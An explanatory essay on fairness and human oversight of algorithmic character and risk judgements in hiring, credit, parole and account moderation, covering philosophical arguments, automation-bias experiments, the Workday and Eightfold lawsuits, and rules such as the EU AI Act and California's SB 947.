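4. So a gatekeeper who relies on a risk score wrongs the person, even if the score is accurate.

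Philosophers who accept the first premise disagree about the second. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Munch and Knudsen point out in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that this definition explicitly includes statistical information. On this view, a lender may use an applicant's credit score but must also consider any rent receipts that are readily available.

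Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a particular way of wronging people into a general rule of careful thinking. A weather forecaster who ignores a barometer breaks the same rule, but the weather cannot be wronged. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that the important fact about individuals is that they partly shape their own lives. Respecting them therefore requires giving reasonable weight to available evidence of the choices through which they have done so, which he calls the "character condition". A second condition requires anyone predicting a person's choices to leave room for that person to choose differently.

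Eidelson gives the example of an employer who rejects an applicant over a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind prisoner in Louisiana, has much the same complaint. TIGER left out everything he had done in prison to reform, and the law then stopped the parole board from considering it. This treatment fails the character condition even if "moderate risk" is an accurate rating.

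Eidelson's account does not require anyone to ignore relevant facts. A parole board may consider that Alexander is 70, though his age is not his doing, as long as it also considers what he has done. By the same reasoning, a separate COMPAS formula for women would be acceptable.

Munch and Knudsen find this account too broad, because someone can violate a person's autonomy, for instance by locking them up, without disregarding their individuality. They think individuality is about agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what a person does. The credit file of Graham, the cinema cashier, records two defaults without the reasons for them, so it contains almost nothing about his agency.

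Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* gives the example of Jake, a security guard who comes to believe that Jada has stolen the purse she is carrying. Jake does nothing because he dislikes his employer, but Basu thinks he has still wronged Jada. *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* describes Spencer, who expects a black diner to tip badly and cites real studies of tipping. If Spencer has read the studies correctly, it is hard to find a mistake in his reasoning, yet his belief still seems to wrong the diner.

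Basu's explanation is that such beliefs treat a person as an object to predict, much as an astronomer treats a planet. Sherlock Holmes does this to everyone, and people resent even his correct deductions about trivial things. Not everyone will share these intuitions. Osborne's reply to Basu, *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, mentions a more orthodox view, that people owe each other only responsible thinking. Basu also accepts that predicting people well is sometimes a way of caring for them.

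Gatekeepers can take a more modest lesson from Basu without settling that dispute. People demand more evidence in a criminal trial than in a playground quarrel, and calling an applicant a thief is closer to a criminal charge. A manager who concludes from a 12% chance of stealing that an applicant is dishonest believes something the number doesn't support.

### An honest applicant with a suspicious profile

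The usual reply to the argument from individuality is that people always judge strangers statistically. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human cognition and practice. A warm reference reassures an employer only because people with warm references have usually been good employees. Even evidence of rehabilitation counts because people who have done similar things tend not to reoffend.

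This defeats the four-step argument, because if its second premise were true, every parole board and careful landlord would be acting wrongly, as well as the software. It doesn't defeat the views of Lippert-Rasmussen or Eidelson, who both accept statistical evidence and object only to leaving out other relevant evidence.

Imogen, a hypothetical applicant, wants to work the till at a pharmacy. She has left three jobs in two years, lived at four addresses and changed her surname. The employer's software estimates a 12% chance that she will steal, compared with 4% for the average applicant. She has never stolen anything, and she kept moving because a violent former partner kept finding her.

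Checking for unequal errors may not help Imogen. An auditor would probably compare men with women and black applicants with white ones, and the software could pass those comparisons while misjudging most people who have fled a violent home. The estimate may also be correct. Perhaps 12 in 100 people with her history do steal, and Imogen is one of the other 88.

Suppose Imogen also handled cash at another pharmacy for four years, and her manager there would vouch for her. Rejecting her on the score alone would then fail both Lippert-Rasmussen's test and Eidelson's, and the employer could avoid this with one phone call to that manager. The employer could also ask why she moved so often, although she may reasonably not want to tell a stranger.

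Suppose instead that Imogen is 19, has never handled money at work and has nobody to vouch for her. If the employer has asked what it reasonably can, both tests allow it to pass her over for an applicant with a 4% risk who also needs the job. Yet Imogen is as honest as she was in the first version. The right to be treated as an individual gives little protection to people who are just starting out, because it does most for those who already have a record.

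### Eye contact, tone and emotion tests

Some systems infer traits from how people look or sound. An interviewer, or software trained on interviewers' ratings, may take a lowered gaze as a sign of evasiveness. But in some cultures people lower their eyes to show respect, and many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable. A flat voice may come from depression, Parkinson's disease or the effort of speaking a second language. Such signals might be useless for judging these applicants even if they predict something about most others.

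Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If a tool is right about 70% of non-autistic applicants but only 50% of autistic applicants, who make up 2% of the pool, its overall accuracy is still 69.6%. An employer with 1,000 applicants would have about 20 who are autistic, many of whom wouldn't have disclosed it, so the employer would probably never find the problem in its own records.

On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a seller of hiring assessments. Criteria sells Emotify as a test of emotional intelligence. In part of the test, applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic applicants. It also alleges that other Criteria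 products, including AI tools for video interviews, may work less well for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers. The complaint is not a finding that the company broke the law.

Part of the ACLU's legal argument would apply even if Emotify predicted job performance well. California and federal law forbid employers to make disability-related inquiries or require medical examinations before a conditional job offer, and the ACLU argues that Emotify probably counts as one or the other, which would make using it that early unlawful. An employer might reply that some jobs, such as counselling, require people to read emotions. That is a reason to test the skill for those jobs, but not to treat the result as evidence of character, since a bookkeeper who can't tell fear from surprise in a photograph may be honest.

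### When many gatekeepers use one system

A wrong rejection does more damage when other gatekeepers repeat it. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of honest applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an honest person who applies to all ten has about a 6 in a million chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same score and the same cutoff, the chance is 30%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing employers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

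Researchers call the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that it can harm employers as well as applicants. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own less accurate evaluator. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if neither used it. This can happen because a shared ranking leads both firms to overlook the same strong candidate, whom one of them might have noticed if they had used separate evaluators.

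Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured how much more often than chance a set of systems all fail the same person. Systems that shared training data had more of these common failures, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. The results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to different tasks. It is therefore unclear whether two employers that use different products built on the same model are more likely to reject the same people.

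Human mistakes aren't independent either. If most managers in a town distrust people from one estate, those people will be turned down across the town even if no employer uses software. One advantage of a shared system is that correcting a mistake in it can help applicants at every employer at once, though the vendor has to discover the mistake first.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading legal case on shared hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and been turned down for all of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read the application but doesn't show why it failed. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers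 make the hiring decisions.

The court's main early rulings settled who could sue and whom they could sue:

- In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims that the software had a discriminatory effect to proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed it part of their screening. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.
- In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period in question.

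Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. At the first stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and at the second she considers whether the applicants' situations are similar enough to be handled in one case.

Press reports from 2026 still describe accusations. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that a California plaintiff accuses Workday's software of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. In August, The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) described a suit alleging discrimination against older, minority and disabled applicants, and said it could have far-reaching consequences.

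A hundred rejections are weak evidence of discrimination on their own. If each application has a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who apply 100 times will be rejected every time by chance. Workday's customers can also set up its tools differently, so a hundred applications through Workday may not all have been scored the same way. A comparison of how the tools treated similarly qualified applicants of different ages would be better evidence, and Workday and its customers hold most of the data for that.

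## Automation bias and what counts as human review

Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. Institutions often say much the same of their own systems, that the software only recommends and a person decides. In one survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. How much that protects applicants depends on whether the review is meaningful, that is, whether the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to reach a different decision. A manager who confirms 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a résumé.

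### Bias, reliance and distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed research on it, much of it from aviation, and described two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a moderator confirms the freeze on Hollis's account although she has sent in a tenancy agreement for her new address. An omission error is missing something because the system didn't flag it, such as a real fraudster whose account looks ordinary. Moderators who review only flagged accounts can't correct omissions. Similarly, a recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications will miss a good applicant whom the software ranks 300th.

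Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

But it often makes sense to follow the machine. Suppose a fraud score is right about 80% of sellers, a moderator working alone is right about 65%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the score is right 0.8 × 0.35 / (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65), or about 68% of the time. A moderator with no other information should defer to the score, and then her review changes nothing. If she always follows her own view, accuracy falls to 65%. She can improve on the score only if she can tell when she is likely to be right and the score wrong, as she might after reading Hollis's tenancy agreement.

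Reviewers can also go wrong by distrusting the AI system. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, a general distrust that makes people prefer human recommendations. Selective reliance differs from both because reviewers follow advice that suits their prior view and discount the rest, so the same reviewer may look obedient in one case and sceptical in the next.

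Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective reliance on advice in three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this tendency. They may have been more careful because the experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to look for childcare-benefit fraud.

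### Experiments on hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct racially biased AI recommendations. They recruited 528 Americans online and analysed 1,526 decisions about 16 kinds of job. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two of another race. The fifth was unqualified. Participants who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to pick two men of one race and one of the other.

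The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on the preferences of real language models, and also tested the reverse bias. This table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the white candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
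| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants followed the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its extreme bias only a little. The recommendations influenced even those who rated them as poor. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

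The study is stronger evidence that recommendations influence people than that people ignore clear errors. The qualified candidates were equally good, so in any single decision, following the AI was a harmless way to break a tie. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, and a reviewer who handles one vacancy at a time may never see it. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants chose him. The results therefore can't show whether people would follow an AI's advice to pick someone unsuitable.

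Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, before choosing candidates. The University of Washington announced that bias dropped by 13%, but the paper describes this as a trend, and none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. These results are too weak for an employer to rely on such a test to counter biased software.

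Better software can make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each with help from AI of varying quality. Those with the higher-quality AI spent less time on the résumés and were less accurate than those with the lower-quality AI, mainly because of how the more experienced recruiters behaved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort.

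Professionals can also follow AI advice much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The bankers' task came closer than most to testing trustworthiness. Applicants had received a loan of 100 units of play currency, which grew to 300, and could return any amount of it. They returned 108 on average. The bankers chose between two of these applicants at a time and earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned. The human-resources staff chose people for an arithmetic task.

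Some participants got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, whichever AI they had. Still, participants with the generic AI favoured men, while those without AI slightly favoured women.

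Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms and followed advice more when it matched their own preferences. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than this suggests, because participants' preferences affected their choices no more with an AI than without one. They may have chosen people they would have chosen anyway. The researchers also report that most participants would have earned more by following the AI. But they had trained it on the same 528 applicants, so its advice on new applicants would probably have been worse.

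Much of the gap may exist because these professionals could see differences between applicants and were paid for choosing well, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had nearly equal candidates and little time. If so, people are most likely to defer when they have little reason of their own to choose differently.

Field data from Denmark suggest that recruiters select women and men more equally when they can look beyond an AI's recommendations. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at the country's largest job portal. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters ignored them and did their own search, and 0.85 when recruiters checked the recommendations and then searched further. Recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, often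 based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may have another cause. The portal also had no data on who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether the recruiters found better candidates.

Other evidence is less favourable to human discretion. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

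### What judges do with risk scores

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced risk scores partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

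Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, although youth raises the risk of reoffending. Those departures from the score were mistaken as predictions but may have been right as sentences, because many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Counting every such departure as an error makes sense only if preventing crime is the sole purpose of a sentence.

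Judges' overrides in Kentucky are harder to defend. From 2011, state law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. Alex Albright found that racial disparities in bail grew after the change. Judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often than judges in counties with more black residents. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants.

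Albright's later work suggests another reason officials follow advice. Lenient recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient, beyond any effect of the score itself. A judge who releases someone on a recommendation may expect less blame if that person commits a violent crime. This deference comes from the judge's incentives, not from a mistaken belief about the machine's accuracy, so training judges to notice automation bias wouldn't remove it.

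Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) randomised whether a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a pretrial risk score. Across about 1,900 cases, the score made little overall difference to bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Analysing the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score's recommendations didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the human decision-maker. One county's results may not hold elsewhere, but they count against the assumption that judges simply follow risk scores.

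### Why character verdicts are hard to check

A reviewer can check a prisoner's release date by redoing the arithmetic, but has no comparable way to check whether Denise deserves 58 out of 100 for honesty. Watching the interview may not help, because an honest applicant and a practised liar may give the same answers. The score may therefore never look clearly wrong. This argument rests on the nature of the verdict rather than on experiments, though it fits Wilson and colleagues' results, in which participants resisted only when the pattern was extreme, and even then not much.

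People can follow a wrong AI suggestion even when they can see the evidence themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A recruiter checking an AI's verdict on a candidate's integrity has less to go on than these radiologists, who had specialist training and the relevant image in front of them.

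Outcomes also come late or never, so reviewers can't learn from them. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people predicted reoffending less accurately without feedback. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that without feedback they couldn't judge the AI's performance or their own.

A trait label can also change how people interpret what else they learn about someone. Harold Kelley (1950) gave students a short description of a guest lecturer before he led their class. Half the descriptions called him "very warm" and the others "rather cold". The students all attended the same class, but those who had read "cold" rated him as less considerate and more self-centred, and 32% of them joined the discussion, compared with 56% of those who had read "warm". Once a moderator has read that Hollis's sales are "consistent with deceptive intent", her polite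 reply may look like part of the deception. Kelley's result is good evidence that labels have this effect. Applying it to labels from software is an inference, and a moderator who distrusts the software might discount its labels.

### The case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they don't reliably recognise bad advice and their overrides don't consistently help. The policies may then do harm by making flawed tools seem safe enough to use. They also let agencies and vendors blame front-line workers for failures those workers had little power to prevent.

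Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This proposal doesn't support a law like Louisiana's, because the state removed the parole board's discretion without first showing that the score should replace it.

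Defenders of human review reply that it can work under the right conditions, and Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) list four. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts about the system and the case, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that fit the role. A tired moderator may fail the third condition, and a manager whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly may fail the fourth.

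A study of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides good field evidence that human reviewers can catch some of a tool's errors. A technical fault caused the staff's screening tool to display some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its displayed score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could also judge the case from the caller's report and the family's records.

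However, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments across many kinds of work and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Together they tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. This supports Green's demand for evidence. An institution that relies on human review should be able to show what its reviewers know that the system doesn't.

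### Designing better review

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people, who used an AI's advice to make meals healthier. The designs reduced overreliance compared with explaining the AI's suggestions, but people liked the most effective designs least, so a busy employer may be tempted to drop them. Deciding first can also entrench a reviewer's poor judgement, because someone who has written "untrustworthy" may be reluctant to change it.

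Another option is to show evidence without a verdict. The marketplace's tool could show the moderator that Hollis changed her address on Monday and listed 14 cameras by Friday, and leave out "deceptive intent". The moderator could then ask whether she had moved house. Attaching an explanation to a verdict is less promising. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. But evidence alone can also mislead if the tool picks out two odd facts from five years of honest trading.

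Employers can test whether such a display helps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with linked evidence. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer more for some groups of applicants than for others, which good average results could hide.

Many institutions could also measure how often reviewers override the system. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but it may mean the system is accurate. The rate also doesn't show whether the overrides are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 fraud flags are wrong, and two moderators each override 100 of the 1,000, a rate of 10%. One chooses at random, correcting about 20 wrong flags and clearing about 80 real fraudsters. The other checks delivery records, correcting 90 wrong flags and clearing 10 fraudsters.

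An institution can test reviewers better by slipping in closed cases with known outcomes and deliberately wrong recommendations, then counting how many each reviewer catches. It can also hide the score in a random share of cases, as in Wisconsin, and compare the results. Both methods suit fraud, where someone can eventually find out whether the camera arrived. There are no closed cases with known answers for honesty in general, so an employer can't easily find out how well its reviewers judge it.

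Software can also help reviewers with limited time choose which decisions to check. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that estimates how biased each decision is and ranks the most biased first. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% for a random 5%. That would save reviewers a lot of time, but the method looks for bias, so it wouldn't necessarily find an honest applicant whom the hiring software had misjudged for some other reason.

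### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest.)

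These provisions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Their weak point is relying on awareness, because knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Article 14 also doesn't specify how many errors reviewers must catch, so a provider could build every required control and still not know whether anyone uses them well. EU law on automated decisions can also cover credit scores. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

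California now has a narrower rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. That reviewer has real authority, because the employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker also gets a notice, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

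The law doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular training or amount of time. In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the law firm CDF Labor Law advised employers to use a trained reviewer and document the review. This advice is sensible but goes beyond what the law requires.

SB 947 would not help Denise because it doesn't cover hiring. An earlier version did, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it imposed notification requirements on "even the most innocuous tools" (HR Dive). Job applicants may get some protection from separate California privacy regulations, which cover hiring and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026), another law firm. Those rules count a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information,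 and has authority to change the decision. This comes close to defining meaningful review, though it doesn't mention how much time the reviewer has.

Even under SB 947, existing employees could be wrongly disciplined over a score for a trait such as empathy. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, said she had struggled with technology that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. If an employer wanted to discipline someone like her over a low score, a manager could listen to the calls and notice that she was kind to the patients. But the law also lets a reviewer corroborate the decision using the data that produced the score. A manager who checked only the voice measurements would find the same hoarseness and might conclude that the software was right.

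## Contestability: notice, reasons, correction and appeal

Contestability is the practical ability to learn of a decision, see the grounds for it, correct any errors in them and have the decision reconsidered. An employee with a hoarse voice, for example, would be safer if she could see her empathy score, learn that it came from measurements of her voice, and explain the hoarseness before anyone disciplined her. Contestability can catch mistakes that a careful reviewer would miss, because the person judged often knows something that isn't in the file.

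Contesting a decision takes six steps:

1. Find out that a system played a part in the decision.
2. Learn the grounds, meaning what information the system used and what it concluded.
3. Correct any facts that are wrong.
4. Dispute the inference that the system drew from the facts.
5. Reach someone who can change the outcome.
6. Get a remedy while it is still useful.

An appeal usually fails if any one of these six steps fails, so small obstacles add up. If 80% of the people who reached each step got past it, only about 26% would get past all six.

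### Four people and six steps

Denise, who scored 58 for honesty when the cutoff was 60, would probably fail at the first step because she knows only that the employer didn't call. If someone told her about the score, she might find nothing to correct in the transcript of her interview. She would object that hedging doesn't make a person dishonest, but the employer would have hired another cashier by the time anyone considered her objection.

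Calvin Alexander received notice, the first step in contesting a decision, when prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible for parole. One of the main facts held against him, an earlier parole violation, did happen. He has a good argument against the inference, since he is 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, but the parole board, the obvious body to hear it, may not give him a hearing. Delay also harms him more than it would a younger prisoner.

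An American lender that refused Rafiq would have to tell him why, so he might learn that his credit file was too thin. The file is accurate but incomplete. He could offer eighteen months of rent receipts, and a sensible lender would look at them, but lenders have no general duty to reconsider a refusal.

Hollis knows that the marketplace froze her account, and a good notice would give her new address and the jump in sales as the reasons. Both facts are true, so she has to persuade a moderator that they don't show deceptive intent. If her rent is due on Friday, getting her $2,300 back in three months may not help much.

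All four mainly need to dispute what someone inferred from true facts, so a right to correct false data would do little for them.

### Why "low integrity" is hard to appeal

Suppose a background check on Graham, the cinema cashier, lists a burglary conviction that belongs to another man of the same name. Graham can disprove it with court records. If the check instead describes him as having "low integrity", he has no specific claim to disprove, because the phrase doesn't refer to any act, date or place. He can produce a good reference or insist that he is honest, but some dishonest people can do the same.

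An accusation of specific conduct can be easier to answer than a claim about a character trait, even when the accusation is more damaging. If an employer says that Graham took $40 from the till on 3 May, he can show that he was off work that day. An institution that wants its decisions to be contestable should therefore state the conduct it is relying on and leave out the trait.

Risk scores are harder to contest than accusations but easier to contest than verdicts on character. An applicant can't disprove a 12% chance of stealing, because the estimate could be accurate whether or not they would steal. But an expert could check whether 12% of similar people stole, or whether the developers left out something important. Few applicants for a cashier's job could pay for an expert, so these challenges usually depend on regulators, unions or class actions.

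The law generally gives people more power over data than over inferences. For example, Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the EU's top court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, so he had a right of access to them. But his right to correct inaccurate data didn't allow him to change his wrong answers. He could have used it if someone had mixed up his script with another candidate's.

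Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people poorly against damaging inferences. They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation and are hard to verify. Before using one, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person judged could then challenge that justification.

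On the evidence so far, a vendor that infers honesty from word choice would struggle to meet the third requirement. The proposal would also move most of the work from Denise to the vendor, which has the data. But a statistically reliable method can still be wrong about Denise, and somebody would have to decide how reliable a method must be.

The proposal also depends on the difference between an explanation and a justification. An explanation describes how the system reached its result, for example that Denise scored 58 because she said "I think" and "probably" so often. A justification is a good reason for her to accept the result, such as evidence that cashiers who hedge in interviews steal more, together with an argument that it is fair to reject her on that basis. A company can fully explain an unjustified decision, but the explanation is still useful because it may reveal that no justification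 exists.

### Rights under American credit law

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, partly because of files on people's morals. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), which began a lawsuit against a hiring-software company, recounts the history. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and much of the information came from neighbours.

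The Act's definition of a "consumer report" goes well beyond debts. It covers information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", among other things. The information must also be used, or meant to be used, as a factor in deciding whether the person can get credit, insurance or a job.

An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. If it intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a description of their rights. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible, show people their files on request, and investigate items they dispute.

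These rules cover notice, reasons and correction fairly well, and the pause before rejection helps with correction. They do much less for appeal. A dispute concerns whether information is accurate and complete, so an applicant can have another person's burglary record removed from the file but can't easily remove an opinion. The employer also doesn't have to change its decision after a correction.

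The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to notify applicants of their decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must either give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The regulations don't let a lender say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So a lender presumably couldn't give "low trustworthiness score" as its reason for refusing Rafiq, though "insufficient credit references" could be adequate.

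But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against him. The official commentary allows the lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Rafiq would probably work that out, but he would have more trouble with a reason such as "type of device used". Federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to reasons, which is why the definition of a consumer report matters so much to them.

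### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Eightfold's software predicts how well each applicant fits a job and gives them a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied through PayPal's website for two senior product manager jobs in December 2025. Bhaumik, who has managed projects for more than ten years, applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold.

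Kistler and Bhaumik don't claim that the score was biased or even that it was wrong. They say that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and ignored the duties that come with that. The Act defines such an agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee, in order to supply reports to third parties. They argue that Eightfold fits each part:

- It assembles information, because it allegedly adds material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to what applicants submit.
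- It evaluates information, because its model compares each applicant with data about other people's careers.
- It supplies the result to employers, who pay for it and use it to decide whom to consider.

The plaintiffs also cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which refers to inferences about applicants' behaviour, attitudes and intelligence. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". Because the statute also covers "personal characteristics", they don't have to show that a Match Score judges character. This helps them because Eightfold describes the score as a comparison between a candidate and a job's requirements, not a rating of the person alone.

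Eightfold denies the allegations. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says in its motion that it makes software employers build into their own systems, and that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided.

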